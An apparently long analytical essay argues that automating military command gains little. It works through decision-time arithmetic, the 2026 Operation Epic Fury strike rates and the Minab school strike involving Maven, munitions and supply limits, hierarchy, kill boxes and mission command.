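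The case for automated command depends on the popular version of Boyd's theory, that the faster side wins, and on that version applying to the choice of aims and tasks, where the pace is naturally slowest and people have the most time to think. If Osinga's reading is more accurate, removing the human decision saves time at a step that trained people often skip anyway. Advocates would then have to show that a machine understands the situation and the enemy better than a commander does, and a faster cycle is not evidence of better understanding.

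## Travel, munitions and supply as limits on the pace of operations

Making a decision faster shortens an operation by at most the time the decision used to take. Aircraft still have to fly to their targets, and trucks still have to bring up fuel and ammunition. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program gains when only one part of it is sped up, applies equally to a military strike.

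Suppose deciding takes a share *d* of the whole cycle, and software makes it *k* times faster. Everything else still takes 1 − *d*, and deciding now takes *d*/*k*. The whole cycle therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *d*) + *d*/*k*)

Even if the decision took no time at all, the gain could not exceed 1/(1 − *d*).

### A strike and an interception

A hypothetical air strike takes 60 minutes from finding the target to assessing the damage, and 12 of those minutes are spent deciding, so *d* is 0.2. If software makes the decision ten times faster, the cycle takes 49.2 minutes, which is 1.22 times as fast. With an instant decision, it would take 48 minutes, or 1.25 times as fast.

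In a hypothetical missile interception that takes 40 seconds, the crew spends 30 seconds deciding whether the object is a threat and what to fire at it, so *d* is 0.75. Making the decision ten times faster cuts the cycle to 13 seconds, which is about 3.1 times faster. An instant decision would make the cycle 4 times faster.

The formula assumes that the stages follow one another. If the aircraft takes off while the staff is still checking the target, the check adds no time unless it outlasts the flight. The formula also assumes that software speeds up only the decision. This understates the case for automation, because software can also search images and assess damage. Suppose the other 48 minutes of the air strike consist of 20 for finding the target, 20 for the flight and 8 for the assessment. If finding and assessing become ten times faster and deciding still takes 12 minutes, the cycle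 falls from 60 minutes to 34.8. The decision's share of the cycle rises from a fifth to about a third, so the human decision limits the pace more as a military automates the other stages.

But much of those 12 minutes may go to assembling the file, checking maps and choosing a weapon, and software can do that work while a commander still approves the strike. If the commander's own judgment takes two minutes and the rest of the 12 becomes almost instant, the cycle lasts 24.8 minutes. Removing the commander would then shorten the cycle by about 8 percent. Most of the gain in this example comes from decision support and machine control.

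Advocates can also point to cases where the flight is short. A drone already circling over the target with a bomb needs only seconds to strike, so the decision may take up most of the cycle. Mosaic warfare, with its many scattered launchers, should create more such cases. But aircraft waiting overhead run out of fuel or battery and have to be replaced.

### Speed and volume

Engineers distinguish latency, the time one action takes, from throughput, the number of actions completed in a given period. Time per strike measures only latency. Advocates of automation have a stronger case on throughput, and the backlog on Hill and Gerras's conveyor belt is a throughput problem.

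A campaign can strike only as many targets a day as its slowest stage can handle. Suppose a force can find 100 targets a day, approve 40, strike 60 and assess 80. It will strike only the 40 it approves. If a machine approves all 100 instead, the force will strike 60 a day, an increase of half, or 600 more targets in a month. Approving targets even faster would not raise the number further, because the force has no more aircraft or weapons to send.

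The force could instead add 50 percent more reviewers, let lower headquarters approve routine targets, or give reviewers better-prepared files. Any one of these changes would also raise the pace to 60 a day, and people would still approve each strike.

Review also removes mistakes. If 5 percent of the targets found are wrong and reviewers reduce that to 1 percent, a force striking 40 targets a day hits a wrong one about every two and a half days. Without review, a force striking 60 a day hits three wrong targets every day. Software that caught errors as well as the reviewers did would avoid most of this harm, so the case for automating approval depends on both the quality of the software's checks and its speed.

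### The strike rate in Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Lacey takes his figures for AI targeting from the American part of the war, Operation Epic Fury.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, according to military statements reported by Defense One (2026), and more than 1,700 in the first 72 hours (Phillips, *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, 2026). US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, later put the total at about 6,000 after 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026) and more than 11,000 after 29 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*, 2026). Dividing the increase between successive totals by the number of days between them gives a rough daily rate.

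| Period | Targets struck in the period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 3 | 700 | 350 |
| Days 4 to 13 | 4,300 | 430 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 |

The busiest day of the war was the first, which the military had spent the longest preparing for. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening attack followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", in remarks quoted in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The rate then settled at less than half of the first day's, although fast targeting should have counted for more once the war was under way.

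This does not prove that approval was no longer the slowest stage. The most valuable fixed targets may have been gone after the first day, and aircraft and crews cannot keep up an opening surge for a month. The 29-day fact sheet also lists more than 11,000 combat flights, roughly one per target. Some were probably escorts, and ships fired missiles too, so the match is partly coincidence. Still, a force that needs about one flight per target cannot double its strikes by doubling approvals alone.

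B-2 bombers flew 37-hour round trips, according to NewKerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. If the outbound flight took half that time and target planning shrank from six hours to a few minutes, the time from the start of planning to the bomb's impact would fall from about 24.5 hours to 18.6, a speedup of about 1.3 times. Fighters based in the region and missiles launched from ships had much shorter trips, so the same saving would have cut their total time by a larger proportion.

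### What Maven did and who approved the strikes

The main targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a single program that lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, and that cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

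Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, gave a similar assurance in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Both men have reasons to defend the system, but a critical Bloomberg investigation, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes, also described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that it ordered an attack.

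The campaign therefore combined decision support with some machine control. People chose its aims and approved its strikes, and it still reached 1,000 targets in a day. Any rival hoping to win by automating command would have to exceed that figure and would need enough aircraft and missiles to do so.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and estimates that 157 to 168 people died, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian officials have given figures as high as 175.

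The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk missile strike. The Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* reported that Cooper told Congress in May that the strike "correlated" with an American one. President Trump has continued to express doubt. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reported that a UN fact-finding mission said in September it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States struck the school and a sports facility, and that both strikes were war crimes. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

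The cause seems to have been outdated information. The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force, and had been part of that base until the authorities fenced it off more than a decade ago. An American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who develop targets were never told. Military databases still listed the site as a Guard facility.

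Several safeguards might have caught the error. The platform staff use to develop targets carried alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site either. Central Command's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Senator Mark Kelly in his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*.

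Accounts of the software's role differ. Semafor's sources blame people, saying that the school would have been a target chosen in advance, whereas AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg's sources say that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Both accounts could be true, since software can recommend a site that people put on a list years earlier. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted in Small Wars Journal, blames both the people who failed to update a database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal."

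The building could not move, so nobody needed to approve that strike in seconds. It had been a school for years, and a comparison of old and new satellite pictures would have shown a new wall and a separate entrance. The hurry came from the volume of targets. Officials had added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the weeks before the war, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which enlarged the database that reviewers had to check.

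Minab also supports part of what Hill and Gerras say about the conveyor belt, because people kept the authority to approve strikes but gave up some of the checking that made their approval worth having. In September, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab is weaker evidence that the pressure was unavoidable, because the United States chose when to start the war and could have struck fewer sites on the first day.

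*Governing Acceleration*, an essay by Anisha Mohammed in the Oxford Political Review, proposes deliberately restoring some delay through compulsory reviews and independent teams that challenge the software's recommendations. This delay slows operations only if review is or becomes the slowest stage. If a force can strike 60 targets a day and its reviewers can clear 80, the reviewers can spend a third more time on each target without reducing the number of strikes.

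Central Command responded by using more software. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), it worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven, which now reassesses the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. This is a sensible use of the software's speed, since it can recheck thousands of old entries that no staff would have time to reread. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a person has to act on what it finds.

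### Munitions and interceptors

Every strike also uses up a weapon. Cooper said in remarks carried by Israel National News that American forces fired more than 2,000 munitions at nearly 2,000 targets in less than 100 hours. In May Senator Jack Reed said that the war had "dramatically expended our munitions stockpiles", but his statement gives no figures. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which published the statement in *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command* (2026). The shortage was probably uneven, because the United States has many cheap guided bombs, which aircraft can drop once they have suppressed the enemy's air defenses, but far fewer long-range missiles and interceptors.

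A force with a fixed stock of munitions runs out sooner if it fires faster. With 1,200 missiles, it can fire 40 a day for 30 days or 60 a day for 20. The faster rate may help a great deal if it destroys launchers before the enemy can use them, but it leaves the force without missiles ten days earlier.

Interceptors are the clearest case of supply limiting operations. According to press estimates, American forces fired between 100 and 150 interceptors from THAAD, a system that destroys ballistic missiles at high altitude, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Pentagon was then receiving about a dozen new ones a year, so the war used up at least eight years of deliveries. THAAD was used again in 2026, when American and allied defenses shot down hundreds of ballistic missiles in the first days of fighting.

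Iran also fired fewer missiles as the war went on. About ten days in, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran had just fired its lowest daily number yet, as quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Iran may have been running short of missiles, losing launchers or saving what it had. At a later hearing covered by Medill, Cooper rejected reports that Iran had kept most of its prewar missile capacity, while Reed said that Iran had reportedly recovered most of its missiles and launchers. Quicker decisions could have helped an Iranian crew fire and drive away before an aircraft arrived, but they could not have replaced a destroyed launcher or dug out a blocked tunnel.

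### Flight times, shells and movement in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tests the argument in different conditions, because it has lasted far longer and involves large armies on the ground. Russia's long-range Shahed drones fly at about 180 kilometers an hour. One launched at a city 600 kilometers away takes more than three hours to arrive, so cutting ten minutes from the launch decision would shorten the attack by about 5 percent.

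Nearer the front, the benefit of faster decisions varies. A small attack drone that flies at 100 kilometers an hour needs six minutes to reach a target ten kilometers away. If the crew takes one minute to decide, an instant decision would make the attack at most 1.17 times as fast. Decision time matters much more when the drone is already overhead, and so does software that lets the drone finish the attack after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. That software guides a single weapon toward a target that a person has usually already picked.

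Ammunition has been a harder limit than either. In early 2024 Ukraine's defense minister, Rustem Umerov, told European governments that his army could fire no more than about 2,000 shells a day, less than a third of Russia's rate. Drones showed Ukrainian gunners more targets than they had shells for, so faster approval would mainly have lengthened the list of targets they could not engage. Better choices about which targets to shell would have helped, and software can contribute to those.

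Drones have also slowed movement. They watch roads and fields for many kilometers behind the front and attack supply trucks. Soldiers often walk the last stretch in twos and threes, at night or in bad weather, carrying what they need. Replacing troops at the front once took an hour or two by vehicle and can now take a day or longer. Here, better sensors and quicker strikes have slowed the ground war. A commander who orders an attack may wait days for the troops to assemble, because gathering them in one place risks an enemy strike before the attack begins.

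Robots would still face limits on travel and supply if they took over the carrying and fighting from people on foot, as an advocate could argue they will. Both armies already use ground robots to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded, but a robot is as visible to a drone as a soldier is, and it also needs batteries, spare parts and a route through the mud.

### Patton's halt in 1944

Long before computers, commanders could make decisions faster than supplies could follow. In August 1944, General George Patton's Third Army raced across France after the Allied breakout from Normandy. Most of its supplies still came from the Normandy beaches and the port of Cherbourg, hundreds of kilometers behind, over roads and railways that Allied bombing had helped to wreck. The Allies set up a one-way truck route, the Red Ball Express, to carry supplies forward, but the trucks burned about 300,000 gallons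 of fuel a day.

Third Army needed about 400,000 gallons of fuel a day to keep moving. On August 30 it received about 32,000. Its leading units crossed the river Meuse and stopped, although few Germans opposed them. By the time the army could advance in strength again, about five days later, the Germans had begun to organize a defense along the Moselle. The fortified city of Metz held out until late November.

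Patton knew what he wanted to do next, and a quicker plan would not have given him more fuel. The decision by General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, to give the armies farther north priority for fuel did matter a great deal, and historians still argue about whether he was right. He could properly supply only one of two thrusts, and choosing between them depended on judgments about German strength, the need for a large port and relations with the British. He had days to weigh these. Scheduling the trucks was a task of control, and a machine might have done it better and so stretched the supplies further.

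### Where decision time does dominate

In some kinds of fighting the decision really is the slowest step, and there people have let machines act for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a person approving each shot. Radars change frequency many times a second, so a jammer that waited for an operator would always be late. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, and only automatic defenses could have cut it off in that time. (Attacks on well-defended networks, by contrast, often take months to prepare.)

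In missile defense, speed can save ammunition, which is a clearer gain than most of those claimed for faster decisions. Suppose a THAAD battery has 48 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If the crew has no time to see whether a shot has worked, it may fire two at every missile, which gives a 96 percent chance of success and lets the battery engage 24 missiles. A faster system could fire one, check the result and fire a second only if needed. The chance of success is the same, but the battery uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per missile and can engage about 40 missiles.

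These functions suit machines because people can settle the hard questions beforehand. A ship's crew has already decided that it wants to survive, that anything flying at it on a certain path at a certain speed is hostile, and which weapon to use. The machine gets feedback within seconds on whether it has succeeded. Even so, errors can be serious when the rules fit the situation badly, as when American missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

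Air defense commanders already draw up ranked lists of what to protect, and software can apply such a list during an attack. If 300 missiles approach ten bases and the interceptors can stop only 150, the software can use the list to choose within minutes which bases to sacrifice. Advocates may reply that an attack this large turns missile defense into a question of command, but commanders set the priorities in advance. The list may fit an unexpected attack poorly, though the commander can revise it before the next one. Commanders usually have hours or days for larger decisions, because the ships, aircraft and new interceptors involved will take at least that long to arrive. For example, a commander with 48 interceptors and no resupply for two weeks has to decide how many to fire tonight, whether to move ships closer, and whether to attack the enemy's launchers instead.

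## How hierarchy, doctrine and standard procedures reduce coordination

Armies divide a force into groups, so that most units have to coordinate with only a few others. Advocates of automated command count all the ways in which units could interact and conclude that no human staff could manage them all, but armies rarely try to.

If every unit in a force of *n* units had to coordinate with every other, there would be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or 4,950 for 100 units. Suppose a commander instead divides the 100 units into ten groups of ten and makes one unit in each group its head. Each group has 45 internal links, for a total of 450, and the ten heads have another 45 among themselves. That makes 495 links, a tenth of the original number. An ordinary unit now coordinates with nine others and a head with 18, instead of 99.

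The saving grows with the size of the force. If every group at every level has *s* members, a force of *n* units has *s*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which rises in proportion to the number of units. A force of 1,000 units in groups of ten at every level has 4,995 links, compared with 499,500 if every pair of units were linked.

The number of links is only a rough measure of work, since one busy link can occupy a whole staff. The group heads also handle all communication between groups, and a message that passes through two of them takes longer and may arrive garbled. Grouping helps only if most of the necessary coordination happens inside the groups.

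### Why groups can work separately

Whether hierarchy reduces coordination depends on near decomposability, a property the American social scientist Herbert Simon described in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In a nearly decomposable system, parts interact strongly within their own group and weakly with the rest. Each group behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a longer one the other groups affect it only through their overall condition.

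Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room have about the same temperature, though the rooms still differ, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building. Similarly, a corps commander tracks each division's position, strength and fuel instead of every squad's movements. Simon thought departmental boundaries work much like the walls of the rooms, because most people in an organization deal regularly with only a few others.

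He also showed how much easier a problem becomes when its parts can be solved separately. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each would take a thief about 50 billion billion tries on average to open. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one by one in about 500 tries. Similarly, a commander could assign the frigate and its eight uncrewed vessels to four tasks in 262,144 ways. If planners divide the nine vessels into three groups of three and treat each group separately, they have 64 possible assignments to consider per group, or 192 in total. But this works only if one group's choice does not interfere with another's, and somebody has to make sure that two groups do not both go after the same radar.

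Grouping also limits the damage from interruptions. Simon imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. The other doesn't, so his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he answers the telephone. If there is a 1 percent chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that the second man needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000.) A staff with one tightly connected plan for 100 units has the second man's problem, because the loss of a single vessel can force it to start again.

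In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, the philosopher Paul Cilliers agrees that complex systems need hierarchy but finds Simon a little optimistic about the connections that cut across it. These connections have nonlinear effects that are hard to predict, so a weak link between two groups may matter a great deal. In war, for example, the enemy can break through a small gap between two divisions.

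### Processing more information or needing less

Jay Galbraith, an American organization theorist, applied similar reasoning to management in the 1970s. He argued that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people must exchange while they carry it out. Organizations first rely on rules, targets and a chain of managers who deal with exceptions. When there are too many exceptions, an organization can handle more information through better information systems or direct contact between departments. It can also reduce its need for information by keeping spare resources or giving each group everything its task requires.

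The military historian Martin van Creveld described the same choice for armies in *Command in War* (1985). In a passage quoted at the start of *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, he writes that an organization short of information can either process more of it or redesign itself and its task to "operate on the basis of less information". He saw no other option and expected an organization that did neither to perform worse.

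Armies have long organized themselves to need less coordination, while advocates of automated command concentrate on processing more information. *The Case of the Prussian General Staff* describes how British divisions became complete units that could fight alone, join into larger forces or replace one another. The Prussian chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke standardized his divisions down to the number of spoons and cooking pots, so that a commander could move from one to another and know what he had. A division with its own guns and supply wagons seldom has to ask for another's. This arrangement is somewhat wasteful, because one division's guns may stand idle while a neighboring division is short of them.

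### What each device takes off the commander's desk

A boundary is a line on the map between neighboring units. Within its own boundaries, a unit can usually move and fire without asking its neighbors, so the higher headquarters doesn't have to decide who is responsible for each hill or approve each movement near it. Units still have to coordinate before they fire or move across a boundary. Boundaries can also make a force less flexible. The Strategy Bridge criticizes Central Command and the US Army's VII Corps for following such control measures rigidly in 1991.

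A fire support coordination line serves a similar purpose for air attacks. Between the friendly troops and the line, the land commander controls all air strikes, because a mistake could kill his own soldiers. Beyond it, aircrews can attack without his approval of each target, although they should warn any commander the attack might affect. This relieves the land commander of decisions about distant targets. But the line has to be in the right place. Near the end of the 1991 ground war, army commanders set it well ahead of their troops, and Air Force officers complained afterwards that this had hindered the bombing of fleeing Iraqi units.

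Each day's air tasking order sets the targets, times, tankers and radio frequencies for every mission, so that thousands of crews do not have to negotiate with one another. The orders of 1991 ran to 5,000 pages, according to the foreword to *The Command or Control Dilemma* (1997) by Roman, an Air Force intelligence officer. They were slow to produce, and General Merrill McPeak, then the Air Force's chief of staff, complained that "we have hitched our jets to a hot air balloon". Staffs still issued a new order every day by working on several days' orders at once. This gave the coalition high throughput, but it was slow to respond to targets that moved.

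Drills reduce how much leaders have to explain. When an enemy ambushes an infantry platoon at close range, the soldiers under fire shoot back and assault, while those outside the ambush fire in support. The platoon leader doesn't have to assign a job to each of 30 people, and the company commander doesn't have to do anything at first. An operator who sends a drone swarm a preset tactic saves the same effort. But an enemy who knows a drill can prepare for it.

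Armies also limit each commander's span of control, which is the number of subordinates who report directly to him. The British general Ian Hamilton thought one person could effectively manage three to six others. A division commander with four brigades reads four main reports, and the brigade commanders deal with everything below brigade level.

A narrow span of control means more levels of command, and each level takes time. US Army leaders follow a rule of thumb that a headquarters should use a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to its subordinates. If an attack is 24 hours away and the order passes through four headquarters, the platoons at the bottom have 4.7 hours left to prepare. With three headquarters, they would have 7.1 hours. Software that drafted orders faster would help, and the commander could still approve them.

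### A kill box from request to execution

A kill box is a block of ground and the airspace above it where aircraft can attack without clearing each strike with the headquarters that set it up. According to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022), planners in South Korea and West Germany devised the first ones in the late 1970s. The main steps are well known, but the detailed method is in the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), which has restricted distribution.

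Suppose enemy artillery is gathering in a valley 40 kilometers ahead of an army division, and the division asks for a kill box there. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center's history of the first manual, the land commander can set one up after consulting the superior, subordinate, supporting and affected commanders. The staff check whether friendly patrols are in the valley and whether anyone plans to fly helicopters or fire rockets through it. They identify the box by its square on a worldwide grid, whose smallest squares are about nine kilometers from north to south.

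They also choose the type of kill box. A blue one allows air attacks without further coordination. A purple one combines air attacks with artillery, for example by keeping aircraft above a certain height while shells pass below.

The air headquarters then publishes the box in the airspace control order or an update to it. The order tells every unit how the force is using the airspace. Fillman and DeFore insist on this step because a pilot or gunner who doesn't know about the box may fire on friendly forces or fly into their shells. In past large operations, headquarters may have issued up to 12 updates a day in the opening phase.

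A pilot who arrives over the valley checks that the kill box is open, looks for the guns, confirms that the rules of engagement allow an attack, and strikes. Setting up the kill box settled beforehand who else might be in the way, though it did not make everything in the valley a legitimate target. When friendly troops approach, the headquarters closes the box and notifies everyone who might use it.

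Suppose 30 aircraft each make two attacks, and without a kill box every attack would require calls to three headquarters. The kill box replaces those 180 calls with one round of consultation, one published order and a short radio check by each crew. But it takes time to set up. If updates come every two hours, a target that appears just after one update may have to wait for the next, though the manual offers other methods for urgent targets.

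The history of kill boxes also shows how procedures can fail. When the services published their first joint manual in 2005, its writers assumed that programmers would add kill boxes to the software that produces the airspace control order. The programmers never did, because the Air Force had decided to replace that software and stopped paying for major upgrades, though it still had no replacement in 2022. Units invented local workarounds. The manual's 2014 and 2018 editions contained instructions that the software could not carry out, and nobody noticed until a review in 2020.

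Fillman and DeFore describe a test in December 2021 that produced a version more than a dozen existing systems could handle, though staffs still had to track by hand whether each box was open. They also found that the long delay had an accidental benefit, because the old message format had remained the one that every service could read. The services needed 16 years to get their computers to handle a box in a compatible way. This is a problem for skeptics who assume that doctrine works as written, but it is at least as much of a problem for the idea that any sensor will soon be able to work with any weapon.

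### Whether hierarchy still works under pressure

Anna Simons, an anthropologist at the Naval Postgraduate School, argues for hierarchy in *21st-Century Challenges of Command* (2017), a paper for the U.S. Army War College. She studied American special operations commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq, who had too little time and too much incomplete information. The foreword summarizes her view that hierarchy is "the most powerful antidote to paralysis humans have yet invented".

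Simons's remedy is a single hierarchy, in which one commander and staff are responsible for a war from first plan to end. The officers she observed had to coordinate with other American forces, coalition partners, Afghans, aid organizations and the press. Competing chains of command caused much of their trouble, and units and commanders kept rotating out. Simons did not study drone swarms or compare human staffs with machines. Her evidence suggests that some coordination overload comes from how governments organize a war, and faster software would not resolve a dispute over which headquarters is in charge.

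Other writers think hierarchy is part of the problem. Anthony King's *Command in the Twenty-First Century* reports that Anthony Zinni, a retired Marine general who led Central Command, thinks most organizations have become too complex for one leader to direct. Zinni wants leaders to involve more people in decisions, which is very different from handing those decisions to a machine.

Black, Lucas and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Command and Control in the Future*, a RAND Europe study for the British Ministry of Defence. They argue that complex problems, in which small changes can have large and unpredictable effects, require a move away from step-by-step processes and hierarchical structures. They think the older methods may remain useful for simpler tasks and expect several forms of command to operate side by side. A staff can schedule tankers by a fixed procedure, for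 example, even if it cannot plan a campaign with a dozen allies that way.

The RAND Europe study therefore weakens any claim that existing hierarchies are good enough. It gives less support to the claim that complexity is overwhelming commanders, because Black and colleagues say it is hard to tell without good measures whether complexity is increasing or only changing form. They want people and machines to share the work of interpreting information, and they warn that even the most efficient command system cannot make up for a shortage of forces.

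### The need for variety

Advocates of automation can draw a more general objection from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Under his law of requisite variety, published in 1956, a controller needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it has to control. Suppose an enemy can attack in 12 ways, and any one response leads to a different result against each attack. A defender with three responses cannot reduce the number of possible results below four (12/3), and needs 12 responses to guarantee the same good result every time.

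Fixed procedures reduce the variety of a force's actions, which an enemy can exploit. In December 1972, American B-52 bombers attacked Hanoi on three successive nights, flying much the same routes and making the same turn after dropping their bombs. North Vietnamese missile crews learned the pattern and shot down six on the third night. On December 26, planners sent 120 bombers from several directions at once and lost two. Attacks on the missile sites probably also helped reduce losses. Human planners changed the procedure within a week, but people died because of the delay.

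Roman adds that each level of a hierarchy filters and alters information, which may then arrive too late to be useful. He wanted fewer levels and wanted every unit to be able to see the information. But he did not want to replace the hierarchy with a network, arguing that "War requires commanders, not collaborators" because somebody has to make the decisions that put lives at risk.

Skeptics can answer Ashby's objection in part. The controller in his law can be the whole force, so the general doesn't need a response to every enemy move if the battalions have the responses. That is one reason armies let subordinates choose their own methods. The law also applies to machines, so a program with three responses is no better off than a staff with three. Even Lacey's fully automated force is a hierarchy of software agents.

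But Clark and colleagues designed the mosaic force to avoid these limits. If planners permanently assign each radar vessel to the same few missile vessels, they have in effect rebuilt the destroyer out of smaller parts. The enemy can learn which vessels work together, and a commander who needs a weapon from another group has to ask for it.

### What the lost combinations are worth

Hierarchy makes coordination manageable by giving up some possible combinations of units. Suppose the 100 units consist of 50 sensors and 50 missile launchers, which could form 2,500 sensor-launcher pairs. If planners divide them into ten groups with five of each, only 250 of those pairs are within a group.

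The value of the other 2,250 depends on how hard it is to find a suitable launcher. Suppose a sensor finds a target, and each launcher has the same independent chance of being in range, loaded and free to fire. The table shows the chance that at least one launcher can fire at the target.

| Launchers the sensor can call on | If each has a 30% chance | If each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Its own group (5) | 83% | 23% |
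| Its own group and one neighbor (10) | 97% | 40% |
| The whole force (50) | Over 99.9% | 92% |

Asking one neighboring group provides most of the benefit of searching the whole force when suitable launchers are common, but when they are rare, the groups miss most of the targets that the full network could strike. The example assumes that every link works, and it probably exaggerates the network's advantage because planners group units they expect to need each other and distant launchers are often out of range.

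Nobody knows how often a real force would need a combination that its planners had not foreseen, and the need probably differs between a fleet chasing mobile missile launchers and an army holding a front. Even where such combinations are very useful, finding the one free launcher among 50 is a matching task, which the 2020 proposal already assigned to software under a human commander.

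## Mission command as an alternative to central machine coordination

Dividing a force into groups reduces the number of connections between units. Commanders can also reduce the number of decisions that reach them by telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. Armies call this mission command. It can let commanders direct a large, scattered force without a central coordinator, human or machine.

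### From Prussia to the US Army

Prussian officers developed mission command, or *Auftragstaktik*, after Napoleon crushed their army at Jena in 1806. They came to think that an officer at the scene often understood a battle better than the general staff, and would respond sooner if he could act on what he saw. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. He warned that a commander who kept intervening would take on more of other people's work than he could handle. The German army wrote the method into its regulations in 1888.

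The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), which officers still cite as the Army's principal manual on command, lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The previous edition also used the term "mission command" for a staff function, which the 2019 edition dropped. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) presents this narrower meaning as a lesson learned since 2012. The Army still emphasizes the human side of war. In the foreword to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve wants soldiers to decide and strike faster, but still calls war "a human contest of wills".

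### How units coordinate without waiting for orders

A commander's intent is a statement of an operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation the commander wants at the end. The Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. Shared training supplies much of what the paragraph leaves out, because officers who learned the same doctrine use the same terms and expect similar things of one another.

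Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation, at which point the Army treats departing from it as a duty. They should consult the commander if there is time, but must act alone if they cannot reach the commander or the opportunity would pass. Before acting, they must consider whether the change serves the commander's intent and whether it is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation.

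Under mission command, subordinates report by exception. The commander lists in advance the few facts that matter for the decisions ahead, and subordinates report those, along with anything unforeseen that could affect the mission. Otherwise they announce what they are about to do and go ahead unless the commander forbids it. A unit working this way carries on if the radio fails, whereas one that needs approval for every change has to stop.

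Suppose five companies each face 12 unplanned decisions an hour, and their battalion commander needs two minutes for each one. The commander can make only 30 of the 60 decisions, so the backlog grows by 30 every hour, much as it does on Hill and Gerras's conveyor belt. If the company commanders settle nine out of ten themselves, the battalion commander has six left each hour, which take 12 minutes.

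### Two companies out of contact

In a hypothetical case, a battalion has to keep the enemy off a bridge until six in the morning so that the rest of its division can cross. Company A blocks a road to the north, and Company B holds a ridge to the south. At midnight, both companies lose contact with the battalion and with each other. An hour later, Company A's scouts see the enemy column leave the road and take a farm track that runs between the two companies toward the bridge.

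A's orders are to hold the road, but holding an empty road no longer protects the bridge. A's commander leaves one platoon there in case a second column arrives and moves the other two to where they can fire on the track. A stream marks the boundary between the companies, and battalion procedure forbids firing across it without contact, so A attacks only on its own side.

B's commander hears the firing and knows from training with A that it would not have left the road unless the enemy had, and that it will stay north of the stream. B sends one platoon to cover the end of the track near the bridge and keeps the rest on the ridge. Neither company knows exactly where the other is, yet they protect the same bridge without shooting at each other. When the radios work again, A reports that the column left the road and leaves out the details of its own moves.

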